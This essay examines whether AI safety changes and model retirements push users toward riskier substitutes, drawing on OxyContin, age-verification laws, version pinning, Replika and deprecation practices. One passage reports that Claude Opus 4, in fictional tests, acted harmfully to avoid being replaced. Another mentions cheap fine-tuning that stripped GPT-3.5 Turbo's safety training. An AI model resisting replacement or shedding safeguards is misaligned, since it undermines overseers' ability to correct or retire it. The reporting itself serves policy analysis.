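People who would have started on the old version now start on the safer one, and in the example each of them does 6 points less harm. Suppose 40% of existing users switch to the substitute, raising the average harm across all existing users from 10 to 12.4. For every 100 existing users, 40 newcomers would cancel the increase.

This assumes that the newcomers would have come anyway. Anyone who comes only because of the product's safer reputation adds 4 points of harm.

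According to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020), a summary of Powell and Pacula's study, the main hope for the reformulation was that fewer people would start misusing the drug, but first-time admissions to treatment did not fall.

A substitute can also become more attractive as more people use it. Economists call a market with many buyers and sellers a "thick market" (Harvard Gazette, *How friends helped fuel the rise of a relentless enemy*, 2024). People often start using drugs through other people, so one person's use can increase demand among others. Cutler and Donahoe (2024), in *Addiction, Thick Market Externalities, and the Persistence of the Opioid Epidemic*, estimate that the United States would have had 88% fewer opioid deaths without these thick-market effects and the lasting effects of earlier prescription addiction. Their estimate covers the whole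 epidemic since 1990, so it doesn't show how much the new OxyContin contributed.

In the invented example, if 20% of users switch at first and the rest accept the new version, average harm falls to 8.2 and the change looks like a success. If the substitute's market grows and later draws in 35%, the average rises to about 11.4. OxyContin may have followed a similar course, since Powell and Pacula estimated far more extra deaths in 2017 than in 2013.

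The market for uncensored AI models is also growing, and businesses now build on these models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 77 software projects on GitHub that use Venice.ai's service or the uncensored model it commissioned. An AI company that checks the effects of a safety change after three months could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

### Which of the numbers anyone knows

| Quantity | OxyContin | AI chatbots |
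|---|---|---|
| Accept the new version | No reliable figure for people who misused the old pill | Companies can count this but publish little |
| Work around it | 34% of 88 people in treatment who had got high on both pills | Unknown for any particular change |
| Find the old version elsewhere | Unknown, though one Canadian border area dispensed about 242,000 extra tablets | Unknown |
| Switch to a substitute | 33% of 153 people in treatment | Unknown |
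| Stop | 3% of the same 153 | Unknown |
| Harm of the new version | Less snorting and injecting, no clear fall in overdoses | GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations |
| Harm of the substitute | Heroin is deadlier | Tests of how often uncensored models comply, but not of the harm that follows |

The OxyContin shares come from Cicero and Ellis. Of the 153 people they studied, 46 had barely used the drug. Among the other 107, about 48% switched to other drugs, 48% kept misusing OxyContin and 5% stopped. If the new pill was 60% less harmful than the old one, as in the invented example, total harm among these 107 people would have risen only if the drugs they switched to were more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the old pill. Most of those who named a new drug said it was heroin. In a 2012 letter that the Drug Policy Alliance quoted, Cicero and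 two colleagues warned that heroin "may pose a much greater overall risk to public health than OxyContin".

For AI, the best figures are on how much safer the new version is. If harm fell in proportion to the undesired replies in OpenAI's comparison, h_new would be about 5 to 6. With the same invented substitute, the break-even share would then be 21% to 26%. But nobody has shown that harm is proportional to the number of undesired replies.

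The missing shares will be hard to estimate, particularly for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that use of these models is too spread out for researchers to track easily.

### Physical dependence and the pornography laws

People who depend on opioids become ill when they stop, so quitting is hard and they need a replacement quickly. One person told Cicero and Ellis that the question becomes "what will keep me from withdrawal right now". Of the 51 people in their study who switched drugs, only one named a drug that wasn't an opioid.

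Chatbots don't cause physical withdrawal, although losing one can cause grief. A larger share of chatbot users than opioid users should therefore be able to quit, which would make a safety change more likely to reduce harm. Recent laws on pornography websites offer a way to check this, because people who use those sites aren't physically dependent on them either.

Since January 2023, 25 American states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. XVideos and XNXX, its two biggest rivals, ignored the laws. People in the affected states could use a rival site, or hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and keep using Pornhub.

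Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied Google searches before and after age verification laws. They compared each state that had a law with a "synthetic control", a combination of states without one, used to estimate what would have happened without the law. After three months, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower. Searches for a major site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The results held across many different methods of analysis.

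Adding these percentages together doesn't show how many people moved, because each kind of search started from a different level. Google also judges location by IP address, so people who turn on a VPN can be missing from their own state's figures.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers whose owners had installed tracking software. They knew each device's home area, so they could still count visits through a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had blocked access with devices in states where it hadn't, from 16 weeks before each block to 8 weeks after. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time on all pornography sites fell by only 8%. A company that looked only at its own visitors would have greatly overestimated the effect on total viewing time.

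For the 25 most popular sites, they worked out what happened to every 100 hours of earlier use:

- About 50 hours had always been on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there.
- 30 hours continued on sites that complied, apparently through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from sites that complied to sites that didn't.
- 10 hours stopped.

The old version's users in the formula correspond only to the hours spent on sites that complied. Of those hours, 59% continued through workarounds, 21% moved to a substitute and 21% stopped. Since as many hours stopped as moved, the laws would have increased harm to these users only if an hour on the new site was more than twice as harmful as an hour on the old one. The researchers didn't measure harm, but that seems unlikely, because almost all the moved hours went to XVideos and XNXX, and they found no meaningful shift to obscure sites.

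The share of hours of AI use that stopped, a fifth, is much larger than the 3% of people in treatment who gave up drugs after the OxyContin change. Hours and people are different measures, and people in treatment are an unusual group, but one would expect this difference if physical dependence makes quitting harder. Most of the AI use still continued, even without physical dependence.

The study covers only adults, although the laws are meant to protect children. It leaves out private browsing, and most of its devices were computers, while most people watch pornography on phones. The VPN figure is inferred from the time people still spent on sites that had restricted access. A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that Pornhub blocked its visitors instead of offering them a safer version. Some VPN users might have accepted a replacement, as many ChatGPT users accepted GPT-5.

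Britain's rules, which took effect on 25 July 2025, reach more of the substitutes. A year later, all of the top ten pornography sites and most of the top 100 had age checks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Pornhub said its British visitors had fallen by 77%, but the BBC could not verify that figure, according to its article *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites overall had fallen by a third, according to Tom's Guide's *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits*.

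A fall of a third is much larger than the American 8%, which suggests that a rule works better when it also covers rival sites. The true difference may be smaller, because British visitors using VPNs can appear foreign in traffic figures. In a poll for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), 45% of pornography users also said they had visited sites that didn't follow the rules.

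### The cost of switching and copying

The share of users who switch after an AI safety change could be higher than it was for OxyContin, because switching is easier. An OxyContin user who turned to heroin had to find a dealer and risk arrest, while a chatbot user can open a rival service in another browser tab. Leaving is harder for someone with years of saved conversations, and running an uncensored model at home takes a suitable computer, but these obstacles are small compared with those of buying heroin. Brown and colleagues point out that the pornography laws also applied to a market with close substitutes and easy workarounds.

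People who can easily switch models can also easily switch back. Because they can use another model just for refused requests, the formula might work better with shares of conversations than with shares of people.

Pills and models also differ in how long the old version lasts. The supply of original OxyContin shrank as people took the pills. An open-weight model will last longer than the opioid comparison suggests, because copying it costs almost nothing and doesn't use it up, and some users may keep it for good. A closed model disappears sooner and more completely than the pill did, because ordinary users have no leftover copies to look for once the company stops serving it everywhere.

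Drug dealers have an incentive to stretch heroin with fentanyl, which probably caused many of the later deaths. Software has no close equivalent, because models can be copied for free and someone sharing one has no need to make the supply go further. They could still add something harmful to the model before sharing it. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to expect an AI safety change to have consequences as severe as those Powell and Pacula estimated for OxyContin.

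### Harm to other people

Most estimates of the reformulation's harm count overdose deaths among people taking the drug. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, looked for effects on other people. They used state data from 2001 to 2019 and, like Alpert and colleagues, compared states with different rates of earlier OxyContin misuse. Drug arrests and car thefts rose more where misuse had been common. But they also tested several other outcomes, including burglary, child maltreatment and food pantry use, which makes it more likely that one would rise by chance. Arrests also depend on how actively the police pursue drug offences.

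With AI, people other than the user may suffer most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims are harmed in ways that the product's price doesn't reflect. Companies have less reason to prevent this kind of harm because their customers don't suffer it.

If a few people cause most of the harm, the share of users who switch is a poor guide to whether a safety change lowers total harm. The harm added by one fraudster who finds a better tool could exceed the harm prevented when thousands of people accept a safer chatbot. But if the old version would have helped him just as much, his switch adds no harm, even though the safety change failed to stop him.

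Switching may even reduce harm to the user. Someone who leaves GPT-4o for another company's mainstream chatbot could end up with one that flatters less and recognises a crisis sooner. In the formula, h_sub would then be lower than h_old, and each person who switched would reduce total harm.

### Whether the substitute is more dangerous or only less capable

Heroin gave many OxyContin users a stronger high and a greater risk of death. An uncensored model has fewer restrictions than a leading commercial chatbot but is usually less capable. The danger it poses when someone seeks help with a crime depends on how often it answers and how useful its answers are.

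In Sokhansanj's test, ordinary open-weight models complied with 19% of unsafe requests and modified ones with 80%. A person who moved from an average ordinary model to an average modified one would get less help per unsafe request only if the modified model's answers were less than about a quarter as useful as the ordinary model's. The calculation assumes people ask once and give up if the model refuses. Someone who knows a good jailbreak would gain less by switching.

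The difference in ability may be too small to offer much protection. Advanced open-weight models tend to be only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The best downloadable models today are therefore probably more capable than the GPT-4o of 2024, though a home computer may only be able to run smaller ones. A company that restricts its newest model can expect the substitutes to be weaker for a while, but if it withdraws a two-year-old model, they may already be better.

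Ability matters less for emotional harm, because even a weak model can tell a lonely person that everyone else is wrong.

### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Some critics think substitution is a reason not to impose restrictions. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) argues that the British law gave people an incentive to move to "less regulated, less safe alternatives". It describes sites that ignored the rules and told visitors how to get around age checks elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* similarly argues that such laws often fail and may encourage more dangerous behaviour. Applied to AI, the argument is that a stricter chatbot drives away the people its developer most needs to protect or watch.

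Others conclude that a safety change needs to come with action on substitutes and demand. Cicero and Ellis favoured harder-to-crush pills but thought that reducing supply alone would not solve the problem, writing that "as long as a demand exists, it will be met". In the formula, the aim is to lower both s and h_sub.

AI companies could reduce demand for less safe models by offering the warmth and lawful fiction that people leave to find. Governments could make the substitutes safer by holding companies liable for harm from the modified models they deploy, which is one of several measures Gomes lists. Closed services would need attention too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service to weaken the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20.

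Restricting substitutes can also do harm. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments trying to enforce age checks may be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employers rely on, or to restrict open-source software. Trying to eliminate uncensored models could likewise lead governments to control what people run on their own computers. More limited measures leave gaps. Brown and colleagues expect that if phones and computers verified age themselves, people could no longer use a VPN to get around the check, but they could still visit sites that ignore it.

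The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people's reactions cancel out safety measures. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that Americans drove more dangerously in safer cars, which more than offset the benefit. According to the Institute of Medicine, later studies found that drivers did speed more but deaths and injuries still fell. In one of them, air bags reduced deaths by 14% to 26% overall, although more pedestrians and cyclists died.

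Substitution is a strong objection where many people can easily reach something much worse, as in the American states where heroin was plentiful. It is weaker for users of a flattering chatbot, whose easiest alternative is another mainstream chatbot. Developers can also avoid some substitution through design. The Institute of Medicine cites a finding that drivers didn't change their behaviour because of safety features they could hardly notice. OpenAI's safety summaries seem to work in the same way, so a developer that can get the same protection without extra refusals or a colder tone should usually do so.

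## Keeping old versions available through version pinning

If losing a model drives some users to something more dangerous, the developer can let them keep using the old model. AI companies already do this for business customers, whose software may depend on a particular version.

### Fixed and moving names

Pinning works through the model name that a customer's software sends with each request.

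1. A programmer writes the name into the software, for example gpt-4o-2024-11-20.
2. The provider's computers look up which weights the name stands for. For a snapshot the answer never changes, but the provider can point a moving name, also called an alias, to different weights at any time.
3. The request passes through the provider's filters and any router, and a model writes the reply.
4. After the provider retires a snapshot, requests with its name fail until the programmer puts in another one.

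Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that it won't change the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name and will release any update under a new name. The guarantee doesn't cover the system around the model, so Anthropic can still change the router, the safety classifiers (programs that flag risky messages) and the method for picking each word. It warns that these changes occasionally make replies slightly different.

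A moving name doesn't offer this stability, and it may not point to the newest version either. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, an alias typically moved to a new snapshot a week after its release. But OpenAI's undated name "gpt-4o" points to the August 2024 snapshot, even though there is a newer one from November 2024. A programmer complained about this in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* when the November snapshot was six months old.

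Programmers can't always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a different one. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its names between the two releases.

### Why customers pin a version, and the cost to safety

Changing models takes work. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and the new model and compare the answers before switching. A company that has tested its software on one snapshot can put off that work for as long as the snapshot remains available.

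The new version may also be worse at the customer's task. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum about a long list of retirements announced in April 2026, one programmer wanted to keep an older speech model because its successor didn't follow instructions properly. Others had spent a long time retraining old models for their own needs and would lose that work. One planned to try Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before retraining anything with OpenAI again. Developers who move to an open-weight model will have a version that no company can retire, though a single angry post doesn't show how many leave.

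Researchers pin versions so that others can repeat their experiments. In a post titled *Feature Request*, someone asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model, whose behaviour wouldn't "change out from under published results". In October 2026 someone on the OpenAI Developer Forum was looking for saved replies from a GPT-3.5 snapshot that OpenAI had retired two years earlier. Safety researchers also need old versions to stay available. The Keemans could compare GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini only because OpenAI still served both.

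A hospital or bank has a similar reason to pin a version if it has to show a regulator how it tested its software. Its test records describe that version and may not apply to the next.

Pinning can also protect people from a bad update. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, software pinned to the November 2024 snapshot kept using the earlier model. That June, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini from ChatGPT within a week because its monitoring tools were flagging more content, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

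Version pinning keeps known faults in use. A developer can't fix a snapshot's weights without breaking its promise not to change them, so pinned customers get improvements made through training only when they choose to switch to a newer version. If a mental health app still uses GPT-4o from August 2024, its users get none of the later training on how to respond to a crisis. Unlike the people who campaigned for GPT-4o, they may not know which model they are using, because the app's programmer chose it.

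### What remained of GPT-4o

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model remained available mainly in products for businesses and programmers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept it for seven more weeks in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates for the API. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, set separate dates.

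| Way of using GPT-4o | End date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 13 February 2026 |
| API, through the moving name chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| Microsoft's standard service, May and August 2024 snapshots | 31 March 2026 |
| Custom GPTs on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| Microsoft's other types of service | 1 October 2026 |
| API, May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 |
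| API, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 |

In December 2026, OpenAI therefore still serves two snapshots of GPT-4o. Some customers may keep access after January, because OpenAI sometimes lets developers arrange dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

The version that ChatGPT users knew in 2025 disappeared from the API first, because it was available only under a name that pointed to different versions over time. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, but according to Wu it still hadn't by the summer of 2026. Anyone who moved to the API after 17 February got a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

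Price wouldn't have stopped many of them. OpenAI lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. At those rates, a person who sends 30 messages a day would pay about $14 a month, assuming each message includes 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation and each reply is 300 tokens long. They would also have to open an API account and find a program to chat through.

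Users who switch to the API to keep using an old model would also lose ChatGPT's router. Removing the model from the consumer product while keeping it in the API can therefore leave the most determined users with less protection than before.

An outside app could make the move easier by paying OpenAI for access to GPT-4o and selling conversations with it to the public. It is unclear whether this happened on any scale. In the forum post *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a customer of Replit, a service for building software, asked whether its GPT-4o feature used a fixed snapshot that would keep working. The post suggests that Replit still offered GPT-4o to people building software after February 2026, but it doesn't establish that anyone resold the model to consumers as a companion.

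### Routing messages away from the chosen model

Before it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI tried keeping the old model and changing the safeguards around it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that its router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

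By the end of the month, users had noticed the switching. Turley's explanation covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a broader category than acute distress, as The Decoder pointed out. One user's tests suggested that the router also redirected harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's own character. A second hidden model seemed to handle requests that might be illegal.

Many of those who objected were paying for a choice of models. They couldn't turn the router off, and it was hard to tell when it had acted. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who argued that adults should choose the model that suits their "risk tolerance" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that neurodivergent users and people under stress ran into more blocked content and overcautious replies to neutral statements, and one user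 accused the company of discrimination.

Turley answered that the switch was temporary and similar to how ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users would only ask if they suspected a switch, and they still couldn't refuse it.

On 3 October OpenAI changed its routing so that sensitive messages went to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had picked a model that doesn't reason before answering, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI said this version handled distress as well as the reasoning model and replied faster.

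Routing a conversation to a second model helps only if that model does better than the first. The August version of GPT-5 had failed most of OpenAI's hard mental health tests, so sending someone in distress to it might have interrupted the conversation for little gain. The results OpenAI published that autumn compare individual models, so they don't show how many dangerous replies the router prevented.

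Anthropic has since built a more visible kind of switching, mostly for a different danger. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and 5.5. If they flag certain work on cyberattacks, or some biology requests to Opus 5.5, an older, less capable model answers instead. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the newer model still doesn't answer it.

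This design lets people see the switch and decline it, which addresses two of the complaints about ChatGPT's router while keeping the safeguard. It might work less well for someone in distress, because a pause that a programmer can put up with could leave a suicidal person without any reply.

A company can also add information to a conversation instead of changing the model. In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes written by a separate model about signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the new measures improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in difficult tests about suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in those about harm to others. But OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes carefully, so adding them to an old model with frozen weights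 might achieve less.

### Replika's return to an earlier version

Three years earlier, the company Luka had reversed a safety change for some users of its companion app, Replika, by giving them back the old version. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, and many exchanged sexual messages with it.

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data or risk a fine of up to €20 million. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* says the regulator saw a danger to children and emotionally vulnerable people, partly because the app didn't check ages. Over the following days, without any warning from Luka, Replikas everywhere began turning down sexual messages. Prothom Alo's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops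 loving you back?* describes Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his Replika after three years, and whose Replika rebuffed him one day.

Luka had reasons to act besides the Italian order. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* notes that some users had complained that Replikas made aggressive sexual advances. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company couldn't yet make the experience both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone", according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. But users collected advertisements in which Luka had promoted the flirting it was now removing.

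*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* treats the removal as a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange but can use to study cause and effect. It proposes that users judge whether a companion is still the same individual by how consistent its personality is, especially in intimate conversation. A sudden change in those conversations could make the companion seem gone, which would explain why people grieved over what was technically a new filter.

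Later research supports this account. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites work by De Freitas and colleagues on the Replika removal and the launch of GPT-5 as direct evidence that people can experience a major update as the loss of a relationship. It also describes an analysis of Reddit posts made around the time of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse when the companion seemed to have become someone else or when users got little help with the change.

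Those results come from posts in online communities. A disruption brings upset users to a forum and gives everyone there the same thing to talk about, so the rise in distressed posts probably overstates the rise in distress among all users. Even so, a company that makes a chatbot safer for one group should expect a sudden change to put some existing users at risk.

On 24 March 2023, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back* quotes her as writing that the only way to make up for the loss was to give people their partners back "exactly the way they were". The offer covered the whole earlier version, so it also addressed complaints that users' Replikas had lost their personalities along with the sexual messages.

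TweakTown describes users rejoicing, but that is much weaker evidence than the studies of the removal. It doesn't show whether users' distress went away, or whether they trusted the app again after learning that it could change overnight.

The cut-off date limited the risk because no new users could become attached to the old version, and the number of people using it could only shrink. But using the sign-up date didn't separate adults from minors. A 15-year-old who had slipped past the app's weak checks in January would have qualified for the erotic version, while a 40-year-old who joined in March would not.

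### Four ways to offer an old model

A developer that keeps an old version available can limit the harm by restricting who may use it or changing the safeguards around it.

| Design | Whom it serves | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Open legacy access | Anyone who prefers the old version | All its known faults |
| Access for verified adults or businesses | Adults who prove their age, and organisations with an approved purpose | The same faults, but to fewer children and criminals |
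| Old model with current filters | People who like the old version in everyday conversation | Faults that the filters don't recognise |
| Research-only access | Scientists who study or compare models | Almost nothing to the public |

Open access to the old version does the most to stop people leaving for something worse, and it respects the wishes of those who feel the old model helped them. It also means that people in a crisis still get the old model's responses, safe or not. The GPT-4o API comes close to open access, since the main barriers are a small bill and some technical effort. If the old version is valuable enough, a supply meant for one group can also reach another, as happened with the pharmacies near the Windsor tunnel, so a provider would need to watch for resale.

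Vetting customers works best against harm to other people. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security teams two levels of access to its models for finding and fixing weaknesses. Anthropic runs similar schemes for security and life-science organisations. Its security scheme lets approved organisations use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but not yet the newer Opus 5.5. A criminal would have to invent a convincing organisation to get access, which is harder than writing a jailbreak.

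Age checks are a weaker protection against flattery and dependence. They might have kept Adam Raine, who was 16, away from an older model reserved for adults, but they would not have stopped the man in the Connecticut case, who was an adult. OpenAI began using software that predicts whether a user is under 18. This spares people from showing identity documents, but the software will misjudge some users' ages. A business check may also fail to protect people, because the employee or customer who uses the model may be as vulnerable as anyone else.

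ChatGPT offered GPT-4o with current filters from September 2025 until OpenAI retired the model. This arrangement suits people who want the older style for stories, jokes and everyday advice. It works poorly for people who valued GPT-4o mainly in painful conversations, because the router sent those to another model.

Filters also tend to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as the lonely retiree's growing dependence in the Keemans' test, because no single message may look alarming. A flattering answer about a business plan is even less likely to trigger a filter for distress.

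Research-only access lets outside researchers test claims about old models after the public has lost them. It would be particularly useful for the GPT-4o of 2025, because campaigners and critics disagree about how that version behaved, and outside researchers can't settle the question by testing it without a snapshot. But research-only access doesn't let people who miss a model use it, so it won't keep them from switching to a substitute.

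For a model like GPT-4o, which mainly endangers the people who love it, combining several of these features is probably the best option. Existing adult users could keep the old model with up-to-date safeguards, and a label could show when the router had sent a message to another model. New users wouldn't get the old model, so the group would shrink over time, as Replika's did. Some people would still leave because of the router, but fewer than if the old model were gone. If a model mainly endangers other people, for example by helping with cyberattacks, a long history with it is no reason to grant access, and the developer should check what the customer intends to do with it.

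## How fast to withdraw a model

Even restricted access to an old model usually ends, because running it costs money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number offered. A developer retiring a model must still choose how much warning to give.

### Notice promised and notice given

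Some providers promise programmers six months' notice and others promise nothing definite. Their practice doesn't always match the promise.

| Service | Minimum notice | Recent retirements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, 6 months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 3 months |
| ChatGPT | None stated | GPT-4o, 15 days; GPT-4.5, 30 days; o3, 90 days |
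| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 60 days; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61 days |
| Google's Gemini API | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 103 days; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29 days; Gemini 3.7 Flash, none |
| Amazon Bedrock | Usually 6 months, but 45 days for some models launched since September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, 6 months |

GPT-4o seems to belong in the category of models that get six months' notice, and OpenAI did give that much for the May 2024 snapshot. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it cited neither when it gave GPT-4o three months. In one thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum, a user complained that the January shutdown came "without required notice".

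In 2024, Anthropic guaranteed at least six months' notice before retiring any model newer than its first family of models. It now guarantees at least 60 days, and most of its retirements in 2026 have come close to that minimum. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually about a year after launch.

Google withdraws models the fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it announced that requests for that model would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September it said its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements, shows that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash on 1 December. Google will withdraw Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks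 after its release.

This automatic switching keeps customers' software running and immediately removes an old model's faults. But an app may start behaving differently before its programmer has tested the new model. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so the programmer has to notice.

Cloud companies that resell models often keep them available longer than the developers do. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on 30 November 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 8 April 2027 as the end date on Bedrock. If a developer retires a model because it is dangerous, the model may stay available elsewhere for several more months. AWS has also given less notice than its own minimum, with only 34 days for Claude 3 Haiku in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore.

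Bedrock limits how many people are exposed to a model during its long notice period. New customers can't start using the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. Prices may also rise after three months. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the first two rules still apply to newer models. Microsoft schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after launch, closes the model to new customers after 12 months, and refuses all extension requests. It can shorten the notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

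Closing a model to new users can confuse people if the company doesn't announce it clearly. A programmer posting as c-endo reported in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that a new project couldn't use Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google's documentation still listed it as available. In the replies, other users pleaded with Google to keep the model, and one wrote that many people would pay a premium for its original version.

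### Shorter notice in chat apps

People who use a chatbot directly tend to lose access to a model sooner than programmers do, as happened with GPT-4o. Hong reported in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would leave the menu in Anthropic's chat app on 15 May 2026, six and a half months before leaving the API. Organisations get more flexibility than individuals. Their workspaces can turn some older models back on for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

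This order makes sense if the main worry is broken software, since a hospital's program may need weeks of testing, while a person can open a new chat in seconds. It makes less sense if the worry is emotional attachment, which probably develops mostly in chat apps, where users get the shortest and least predictable warning.

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users more notice before withdrawing models since the GPT-4o dispute. On 28 May 2026 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90. It said that few people used either model, but it didn't explain why o3 users got more notice.

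### What preserving the weights gives users

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has released to the public and every model it uses heavily in-house from then on. Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring back a retired model later. By the summer of 2026 the GPT-4o campaigners were asking OpenAI for a similar promise.

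Storing a model doesn't immediately help someone who misses it. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights doesn't include access for the public or outside researchers, and it ends if Anthropic closes. The weights also don't include the system around the model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi praised the promise but wanted practical ways to keep using older models.

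Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat app and to programmers who apply for it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to approve applications liberally, but makes no commitment to do the same for other models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of it.

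Opus 3 was an easier choice than GPT-4o would be. When it came out in March 2024, Anthropic considered it its best-aligned model, meaning the one that behaved most as the company intended, and no scandal over flattery followed. It may still handle a crisis less well than a current model.

Anthropic has other reasons for caution about retirement. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 behaved harmfully to avoid replacement when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that less drastic retirements will make such behaviour less likely. It is also unsure whether models have interests that matter morally, so it now questions each model before retirement and records the replies. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the replies included a request for more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published its support page for people changing models.

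### What the law requires

No AI law in the European Union or the United States appears to give users a right to notice before a company retires a model, or to continued access afterwards. The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content comes closest. It lets a company change a digital service for a valid reason given in the contract, as long as the company tells customers clearly and charges them nothing extra. If the change makes the service worse for a consumer in more than a minor way, the company must warn them reasonably far in advance and let them cancel within 30 days. This right to cancel does not apply if the company lets the customer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

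It is unclear whether removing one model from a chatbot's menu counts as such a change. Even if it does, the law would let the customer end the contract but wouldn't restore the old model, so it would do nothing to stop people from leaving for something less safe.

Authorities have clearer powers to make a company withdraw a model quickly. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Data protection law can have a similar effect, as it did when Italy's regulator acted against Replika. Medicine has rules for the opposite problem of sudden withdrawal. American drug makers must generally give the FDA six months' notice before they permanently stop making certain important medicines, so that patients and doctors can prepare.

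According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, the GPT-4o campaigners complained about sudden model retirements in a written submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The post urges Google not to treat Gemini 2.5 Pro's users the way OpenAI treated GPT-4o's.

### The cost of notice and the cost of haste

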